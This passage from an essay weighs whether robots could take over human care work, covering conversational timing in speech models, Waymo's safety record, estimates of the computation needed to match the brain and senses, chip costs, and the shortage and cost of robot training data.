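Timing also involves deciding whether help is welcome. If a caller says "he's on those, those...", a good listener might offer "blood thinners?" If the caller gets a date slightly wrong, people usually give her a chance to correct it herself. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* draws on research into such habits. As its title suggests, responding to a direct request is easier than recognizing when help is needed. The paper also points out that most tests cover only timing and the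 user's own interruptions, so a system could have perfect timing on existing benchmarks without ever offering the missing word.

Even so, these are measurable faults in systems that are only a few years old, and people record far more conversation than touch.

### Turning left across traffic

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. The driver has to judge how fast the approaching cars are moving and whether their drivers have seen her and mean to let her through. Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone discovering the rules for doing this. In 2017, Rodney Brooks described how pedestrians and drivers near his home used glances and small movements to settle who would go first, and he expected driverless cars to handle this badly.

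Optimists were wrong too. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

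Raw crash rates for Waymo and human drivers aren't directly comparable, because Waymo has to report even minor collisions to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo's cars also drive mainly in cities, where crashes are more frequent than on motorways. One set of studies therefore corrected the human figures for unreported crashes and for vehicle and road type. Another used insurance claims from other people who blamed the car or its driver for damage or injury, and matched the human figures to the areas where Waymo operates.

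| Method | Miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to the police | 7.1 million | 55% lower |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% lower |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% lower |
| Insurance claims for injury | 25.3 million | 92% lower |

The insurance results were almost as good when Waymo was compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems, with 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars led to only two injury claims in those 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have been expected to cause about 26. Two claims are too few to be confident of the exact percentage, but luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

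A later study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Levy and Murnane's left turn takes place. It also found that the rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% below the human rate. Waymo staff took part in all this research. Even the largest study covers little more than a quarter of the distance the fleet had driven by February 2026.

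Waymo's record does not apply to driverless cars in general. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, though tests like these deliberately include difficult situations.

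Waymo's failures often involve situations in which people rely on shared understanding. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers learn to treat with great caution. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road. Human drivers at a dark junction take turns, with the help of nods and waves. The cars could treat the junction as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, who fell behind because so many requests arrived at once.

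Crash rates also don't measure how considerately a car drives. A car that gave way to everyone would seldom hit anybody, but it would infuriate the drivers behind it. Traffic is also an unusually simple social setting, with written rules, painted lanes and other people who mostly want to get past. The robotaxis are strong evidence against the prediction that machines could not drive safely among people without a human feel for them, but much weaker evidence about how machines would do in a bedroom, where a wince may mean that the other person now wants something different.

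### Who is doing the caring

Even if a machine did all of this well, people might value its attention less. In experiments published in 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In nine studies reported in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues gave people AI-written responses and attributed some of them to a human. People rated the supposedly human responses as more empathetic and supportive, and some preferred to wait for a human reply than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

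Persuasion may be different, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. This makes some sense, because a fact about a charity is equally useful whoever supplies it, while sympathy is valuable partly because someone has chosen to give it.

The words in Rubin's studies were equally good under either label, but a preference for human sympathy could still limit how much care work machines take over, particularly if patients can choose and the law requires machines to identify themselves. Preferences may vary with the task, so a patient who wants a person beside her when she is frightened may be glad to have a machine help her use the toilet.

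## How much computation would human senses take?

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies use widely, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

### Copying the retina or doing its job

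The amount of computation needed depends on whether engineers want to reproduce what a sense does or emulate its biology. Estimates for the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, show that these two goals can require very different amounts.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counted what the retina does for the rest of the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. He assumed that each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the scene, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so the whole job takes

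1,000,000 fibres × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, also considers neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Scaled up to a whole retina, these networks would need an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If we treat an instruction and a FLOP as roughly equal, that is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

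Moravec's count is probably too low, because the retina also anticipates motion and adjusts to changes in light. The networks may do far more arithmetic than the cells' job requires, yet they aren't full emulations, since they copy the cells' signals and not the chemistry that produces them. Functional replication is the relevant standard for the cost claim, because a robot carer needs to notice that a frail woman is swaying but doesn't need to send the same pulses down a million fibres to do it.

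### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 1,000 per neuron. He acknowledged that 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send that many precisely timed pulses in a second. He was thinking of efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of a thousand neurons.

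Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10¹³. He recalled in 2004 that he had used this figure to predict that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. Hardware met that schedule, as Carlsmith notes that in 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But the bathroom-cleaning robots Moravec expected had not appeared by then, so if his estimate was right, slow computers were not the only obstacle.

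Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how much computing would be enough to do everything the brain does.

| Method | What it uses | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The number of signals between neurons and the arithmetic needed to model each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Moravec's count, scaled up in several ways | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
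| Functional, from the retina | Networks that predict the retina's signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | A program that classifies photographs | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The most an ideal computer could do with the brain's energy | About 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast brains and computers move information | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron to compute whether it fires, which adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within this range too, though he is less sure of that. He also thinks slower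 forms of signalling in the brain add little.

The estimate from the visual cortex starts with the network EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s. It also assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then have 1,000 to 10,000 times the capacity used for recognition, which implies 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the factor of 100 and the 1% share of capacity "very made-up".

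The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer using the same power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. He notes that studying the brain may show how much computation is enough, but not whether a better design would need as much. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates more than the field as a whole does.

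Erdil makes a simpler calculation, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses that each fire 1 to 100 times a second and do about one operation each time. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain's "training" up to age 30 takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. His estimate overlaps with Carlsmith's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because differences in their assumptions partly cancel out. Erdil assumes that neurons fire much more often than Carlsmith thinks plausible, but he allows less arithmetic each time.

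### The senses alone

Enough computation to do everything a brain does would also be enough for the senses. The senses alone should need much less, because the brain also remembers, plans and talks. If the brain's computation were spread evenly over its neurons, the visual cortex would account for 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of Carlsmith's whole-brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The whole-brain ceiling leaves less margin for movement. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate the muscles. The ceiling also leaves out the spinal cord and whatever the body does without computing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the structure of the body, in low-level control and in feedback from the senses. For example, a springy tendon can absorb a jolt by itself, while a robot with stiff joints may have to calculate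 its response.

The main reason to raise the ceiling is that a single neuron may be much more complicated than these estimates assume. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to predict the output of one cortical neuron. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that the network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters, its adjustable numbers. Carlsmith says that modelling every neuron this way could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

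Dividing 10²¹ FLOP/s among 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each, which is what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten photographs a second. A real neuron can't classify photographs by itself, so a machine may need far less than 10²¹ FLOP/s to see, even if copying a neuron accurately takes 10¹⁰. The network of Beniaguev and colleagues is also only one way to imitate a neuron, and others may need less computation.

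Carlsmith lists other reasons the figure could be higher, such as a need to model the timing of signals more precisely. It could also be lower, because many neurons may be noisy or do the same job as their neighbours, which could make it unnecessary to model each one separately.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Another approach is to measure how much information the senses deliver, which depends on how nerves encode it. *Sensory Metrics of Neuromechanical Trust* (2017) estimates that a nerve pulse carries 10 bits or more if the exact timing of each pulse matters, but about 0.15 bits if only the average rate of firing matters.

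*Consolidate Viability and Information Theories for Task-Oriented Communications* (2023) estimates how much raw data a communication system would have to send to replicate the feel of pressure and temperature at a distance.

| Source of the signal | Assumption | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A million fibres, about as many as leave one eye | Exact timing matters | 10 million |
| The same million fibres | Only the rate matters | 150,000 |
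| 30,000 fibres, about as many as leave one ear | Exact timing matters | 4 million |
| The same 30,000 fibres | Only the rate matters | 45,000 |
| Touch | About 50 samples a second | Up to 880 million |

The figure for touch is much higher partly because it counts raw sensor readings rather than nerve pulses. *Consolidate Viability* notes that the brain can fill in missing readings and responds only to significant changes, so a robot could presumably manage with less data. The humanoid that Niu and colleagues trained to predict touch has 1,062 touch readings per hand. If it sampled each one 50 times a second at 16 bits per sample, its two hands would produce about 1.7 million bits per second.

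*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second. An ordinary office network cable can carry that much, and a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could perform a million operations on every bit. So a machine can easily receive this much data, and most of the computation would go into working out what it means.

People's behaviour, by contrast, carries only about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give the example of a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five letters to a word, this is ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Meister also told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of them takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He and Zheng call the ratio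 of input to output, about 100 million, the "sifting number".

Even an output this small can take a lot of computing. Whether the woman is about to fall is a yes-or-no question, so the answer is a single bit, but getting it right may take a great deal of arithmetic.

Some people think that 10 bits per second is too low. Case Western Reserve University (2025) reports that its neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, offers a calculation. If a body has 14 main groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, describing its posture ten times a second takes

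14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This treats the joints as independent, but the hip, knee and ankle move together when someone takes a step, so a good code would need fewer bits. *More Electrodes* explains that Zheng and Meister's figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. The carer could move her arm along many slightly different paths and still get the woman safely to her feet, and this measure would count them all as the same action. The two figures therefore measure different things. Both matter for a robot, which has to choose a few actions and also set the position of every joint many times a second.

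Nobody knows why people can attend to only one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A machine doesn't necessarily have this limit, so a robot might watch the woman's face and feet at once if its designers paid for enough computing power.

### The arithmetic inside a robot

We can also count the operations in a machine that already moves and handles objects. Three networks control Figure's humanoid robot. System 2 interprets the scene and any instructions, System 1 turns sensor readings into target positions for the joints, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced while its joints follow those targets.

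System 0 has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. Each time it runs, it uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition, so it needs

2 × 10,000,000 × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

That is about 0.002% of an H100's peak speed, and it keeps a walking robot upright.

Figure doesn't give the sizes of the other two networks in the current version. For the previous version, Figure's *Helix* gives 80 million parameters for System 1, which ran 200 times a second, and 7 billion for System 2, which ran 7 to 9 times a second. Both networks also process images, which they break into pieces called tokens, and they may use each parameter once per token. The table's last column assumes 300 tokens, a number chosen for illustration.

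| Network | Runs per second | FLOP/s with one token | FLOP/s with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 0 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | Not applicable, since it takes in no images |
| System 1 | 200 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | About 10¹³ |
| System 2 | 8 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | About 3.4 × 10¹³ |

Together, the three networks would need about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if the other two handle 300 tokens at a time. The true requirement can't be enormous, because Figure ran the two larger networks on a pair of low-power chips inside the robot. But this estimate covers only what the robot can do now. A later version of the system completed only 56% of its household jobs, and a more reliable one might need much larger networks.

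Conversation takes little computation by the same measure. A speech model with 7 billion parameters that takes a step every 80 milliseconds, as Moshi does, would need about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

A company could also pay for a large multimodal model in a data centre to process a robot's video and audio. Prices vary and change often, so suppose that the model processes one frame of video a second, that each second of video and audio takes 300 tokens, and that the supplier charges $1 per million tokens. An hour would then take 1.08 million tokens and cost $1.08, plus the cost of the model's output.

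One frame a second is too slow for care work, because a person's knees can give way in half a second. Ten frames a second would cost roughly $11 an hour. The cost would be far higher if the software resent the whole recording so far every second. Even at one frame a second, the model would then process about 1.9 billion tokens in an hour, at a cost of $1,900. Engineers avoid this by storing the results of earlier processing.

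### Chips, dollars and watts

To convert a required speed into a number of chips, we divide it by what each chip delivers in practice:

chips needed = required FLOP/s ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation).

At 40% utilisation, meaning that a program uses 40% of the chip's peak speed, an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the lowest price for renting one in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. They report that an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 11 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

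| Required FLOP/s | Chips | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.025 | $0.12 | 34 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | $12 | 3.4 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁶ | 25 | $119 | 34 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | $1,190 | 340 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 million | $12 million | 3.4 gigawatts |

The Forecasting Research Institute's limit allows $125 for an hour of work that the carer does for $25. At these prices, $125 buys an hour of computing at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost less than half the carer's wage, while the top of his main range would cost nearly ten times the limit.

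The answer also depends on utilisation, and 40% may be too high. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) says that the best training runs often achieve only about 20%, and that models in everyday use often achieve less than 10%. At 5%, every figure for chips and rent in the table would be eight times as high. A machine that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $95 an hour, which is still within the limit, but one that needed 10¹⁶ would cost about $950. Together AI, which sells computing, treats low utilisation as a reason for optimism, because better software could get more work out of the same chips.

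At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips would draw about 3.4 kilowatts, or 170 times the brain's 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 34 cents an hour, and the rent normally includes it. Power is a bigger problem if the robot has to carry its own battery, but it could keep fast reflexes such as balance on board and send slower work to a data centre. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes how this plan could fail if each robot needed something like 10,000 high-end chips. At the prices above, that would cost nearly $48,000 an hour.

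Training would be an additional expense, costing about $330,000 to $33 million on the same chips, based on Erdil's figure of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for a person's first 30 years. This assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, which no known method achieves, and it leaves out the cost of collecting the data. But a company would pay for training only once because, as Moravec pointed out, a robot doesn't have to learn for itself as each animal does and can receive a copy of what another machine has learned.

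### Does the cost of computing rule out AGI?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that cost is a major obstacle. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The least likely step, at 16%, is running an AI equivalent to one person for less than $25 an hour.

They think earlier estimates of around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain are far too low. They multiply these by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and by about another 100 because a neuron is computing even when it doesn't fire. In their view, counting only the times it fires is like estimating the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Optimistically assuming that each chip costs $2.50 an hour and delivers 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, they calculate a cost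 of $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

The factor of 100 has some justification, because a neuron that isn't firing may still be processing its inputs. But in many models of neurons, a synapse needs no new calculation until it receives a signal. The computer can then work out what has changed since the last one.

The factor of 1,000 is harder to justify, because it comes from the computation needed to emulate a neuron. If the whole brain needed 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, the visual cortex's share by number of neurons would be 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 classifies ten photographs a second with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, at least 100 million times less. The visual cortex does much more than classify photographs, and does it better, but Carlsmith tried to allow for both differences, and even his most demanding assumptions gave 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

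Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AGI might need much less computing than the brain does. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. The low end of that range is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would have cost only $25 an hour in 2023 at the prices they use. So they argue that cheap AGI is unlikely by 2043, but not that the cost of computing rules it out. Their overall probability is low mainly for reasons other than cost. Raising their probability for cost from 16% to 100%, while keeping the other nine probabilities, would bring the total to only about 2.5%.

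The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025) is more categorical. He argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that forecasters forget that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and as transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of moving data. He says engineers could easily build a chip with an enormous peak speed, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to sustain it. He thinks the performance per dollar of AI chips peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as storing numbers with fewer digits, and he believes these have nearly run out.

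The hardware figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly support him. Transistors per dollar did not improve between the servers Nvidia launched around 2020 and those it launched around 2023. But computing per dollar roughly doubled, so chips were still becoming better value well after 2018, even if the methods behind this cannot be repeated.

If Dettmers is right and chips never improve again, a machine that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would still cost about $12 an hour, because the table of costs already uses 2023 prices. A halt in progress would make replicating the senses unaffordable only if it took far more computation than that, and Dettmers doesn't estimate how much it would take.

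Memory is a better argument for high costs, because counts of FLOP/s leave it out. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 1,250 chips and cost about $6,000 an hour for a single robot, but many robots could share one copy. A machine for care work may also need only a small part of what a brain stores, which includes a lifetime of memories. Figure's three networks have about 7.1 billion parameters in total, assuming the two larger ones are the same size as in the previous version, and would easily fit on one chip.

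An H100 can also read the data fast enough, at least for networks of this size. At one byte per parameter, reading the parameters of System 0 a thousand times a second, System 1 two hundred times and System 2 eight times requires about 82 gigabytes a second. The H100 can read roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory.

Dettmers also insists that true AGI would have to do physical work. He thinks robots will have a limited effect, because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect and many of the remaining tasks are not worth automating. Unloading his dishwasher takes him two minutes, so he isn't sure he needs a robot to do it. He could be right about both data and demand even if computing were free.

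## What else does replication cost, and can the cost be avoided?

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the computing for a robot carer costs about $12 an hour. The robot also needs a body and examples to learn from. Robot bodies have list prices, but nobody has recorded examples of many of the skills a carer uses.

### Why text was cheap and touch is not

The companies that trained language models could mostly copy text that people had already posted online. A company that wants to record how hard a carer grips someone's wrist has to build the sensors, pay a carer to wear them and label what she was doing. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that one supplier, Scale AI, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in less than a year, but it had to produce all of it specially.

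Force recordings also depend on the hand that made them. Any computer can use the same text, but a robot with two flat fingers can't directly use pressure readings from a human palm, and a company that redesigns its robot's hand may have to record some of its data again. If Brooks is right that engineers still lack a good way to represent touch, some of the data they record now may turn out to be useless.

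### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The text part is easy to check with figures Yann LeCun has used, which Le (2025) gives in *Model Distillation*: 10¹³ tokens, 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

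10¹³ × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 3 × 10¹⁰ minutes

That is about 57,000 years of reading without a break, or 171,000 years at eight hours a day. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, so the gap is a factor of 100,000. People took slightly less than a year to record it. Goldberg says that at this rate, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT.

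He doesn't expect to wait that long, because the rate of data collection can change, and it already has. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At that pace, one company would need about 1,700 years to collect a hundred thousand years (876 million hours) of data. The amount of training text has grown too. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, several times the figure above.

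The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of practice as a language model needs of reading, which is doubtful because a robot can start from a model that has already learned from the web what a pillow is and where it belongs. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes a robot model that tidied bedrooms and kitchens in unfamiliar homes, and whose training included only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned pictures. The home recordings covered around 104 homes, and Rivière and Denain say the model did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test homes.

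LeCun's comparison between a four-year-old and a language model counts bytes instead of hours. It gave the child 50 times as much data, on the following assumptions:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

By 2026 he was using different figures. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives about 10¹⁴ bytes for both the child and all the text on the internet, so the child no longer has more data. The child's total falls tenfold if each fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. If only a nerve's average firing rate matters, the previous section's estimate of 150,000 bits per second for each eye gives the child a total of about 2 × 10¹² bytes, a fiftieth of the figure for text.

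So we can't tell from the comparison whether children get more data than language models. LeCun's better argument is about the kind of data. Video is highly redundant, and he thinks this redundancy lets a network learn by predicting what comes next. But neither version of the comparison includes touch.

### A hundred thousand hours at $25

Suppose a company pays operators $25 an hour, the wage we assumed for the carer, to record 100,000 usable hours of teleoperation. Wages come to $2.5 million if every paid hour yields a usable hour. But operators also have to reset the scene and discard failures, so two paid hours per usable hour is more realistic, which raises the total to $5 million.

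The wages are high compared with the cost of computation for training robots, but low compared with that for training leading language models. Epoch AI found that the most computation anyone had used specifically for robot training by mid-2025 was about 10²³ FLOP. At the chip prices in the previous section, that costs about $330,000, or a fifteenth of the wages. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. That is $480 million, nearly 100 times the wages.

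At the same rates, closing Goldberg's whole gap would cost about $44 billion in wages. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the wages are only slightly more than a year of spending at that rate. The work would take about 880,000 full-time operators a year. Giving each operator a robot would add $12 billion if the robots cost $13,500 each and $114 billion if they cost $130,000, though several shifts could share each robot to reduce that. The sum is large but not absurd, and a bigger obstacle is that nobody knows whether that much data would be enough, or whether much less would do.

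Robot companies have had enough computing power. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computation used for leading models in other fields. The gap between particular models can be much wider. π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, including the training of the language model it started from, while the chatbot Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 8,000 times as much. Many of the best robot models come from laboratories that also build the largest AI models, so Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of data, and perhaps hardware, keeps them from using more computation. If so, robots could improve quickly once data is plentiful, because the chips are already available.

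The figure may be low partly by choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) points out that robotics laboratories mostly use small vision-language models because these are already good enough for tasks such as interpreting a command.

### Recording people instead of robots

Since 2025, the largest collections have recorded people at work, which is cheaper because nobody has to buy or steer a robot. Generalist gave people low-cost wearable devices. Xiaomi (2026) used a method called UMI, in which people hold a robot-style gripper whose movements a robot could copy. Dyna Robotics (2026) used only first-person video. Nvidia has released part of Human-1M, a large collection that pairs first-person video with head and hand tracking, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026).

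| Model or collection | Date | Hours | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | April 2025 | About 400 | Mobile robots in homes |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | People handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | The same, from wearable devices |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | 100,000 | People using hand-held grippers |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, later training | July 2026 | Over 7,200 | Robots in homes |
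| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1 million | First-person video of people |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | 1 million, of which 100,000 are public | First-person video with tracking |

A million hours is 114 years, so even the largest collections are nearly 900 times smaller than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

Video doesn't record force, so a carer taking a tenth of a woman's weight looks much like one taking a third of it. O'Shei notes that film of human hands shows what people intend to do with an object, but not the torque in their joints, what they feel, or the limits of any particular robot's wrist. Ordinary internet video is also two-dimensional. Goldberg says that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but that recovering exact finger movements from it is a "Grand Challenge" that nobody expects to solve soon.

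Companies have found human video useful anyway. In the trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure's robot succeeded far more often after training on videos of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier version learned to walk to a named place, such as the fridge, from human video alone, but navigation doesn't depend on grip. For handling objects, DYNA-2 and GEN-1 still needed some practice on the actual robot, though sometimes very little. Dyna Robotics says 13 minutes of data was enough to teach a pair of robot hands to unscrew a bottle cap.

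### Practising in simulation

A simulator costs almost nothing per hour and records every force exactly. It works well for walking and flying, so robots could learn balance this way. Goldberg says it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Friction depends on tiny bumps in a surface, and soft materials bend in ways that engineers can't measure well enough to simulate. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Human skin over sore muscle must be about as hard to simulate as anything a robot will touch.

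A learned world model is meant to avoid the need to simulate the physics. It is a network trained on a large amount of video to predict what a robot's camera will see after a given movement, so that the robot can practise inside the predictions. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes one trained on 44,000 hours of human video. The videos don't record motor commands, so, as VentureBeat reports, the system first trains with "latent actions", compact codes that it infers from how the picture changes. Later training connects its predictions to a particular robot.

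The finished model can keep predicting for over a minute at ten frames a second, but a glass can slip through someone's fingers in the tenth of a second between frames. And because the model predicts pictures, it may, like the video it learned from, show a hand closing on an arm without representing how hard the hand is squeezing. LeCun objects that models like this waste computation on unpredictable detail and so produce a blurry average. He would have the network predict an abstract summary of the scene instead, though he has a commercial interest in that approach.

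Goldberg prefers another source of data, robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages for paying customers. To make robots reliable enough for such work, he recommends combining learned skills with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how to move an arm. Collecting data on the job should work where mistakes do little harm. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, but a care home could not let a robot learn to lift people that way.

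### Does more data keep helping?

In language modelling, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data, computation or parameters. Generalist reports one for robots:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of data in the general first stage of training. L is the model's error when it predicts the next movement, after further training on a particular kind of task. D_c and α are constants that the company fits for each kind of task. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, but 2⁵, or 32, times as much if α were 0.2. With the smaller α, a company with a million hours of data would need 32 million.

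A smaller error in predicting movements doesn't guarantee a better robot, since a nearly correct movement can still knock over a cup. So Generalist also compared its models on real robots, with judges who didn't know which model was which, and found that more first-stage data raised success rates. It also found that its smallest models stopped improving as the data grew, and that the variety and quality of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

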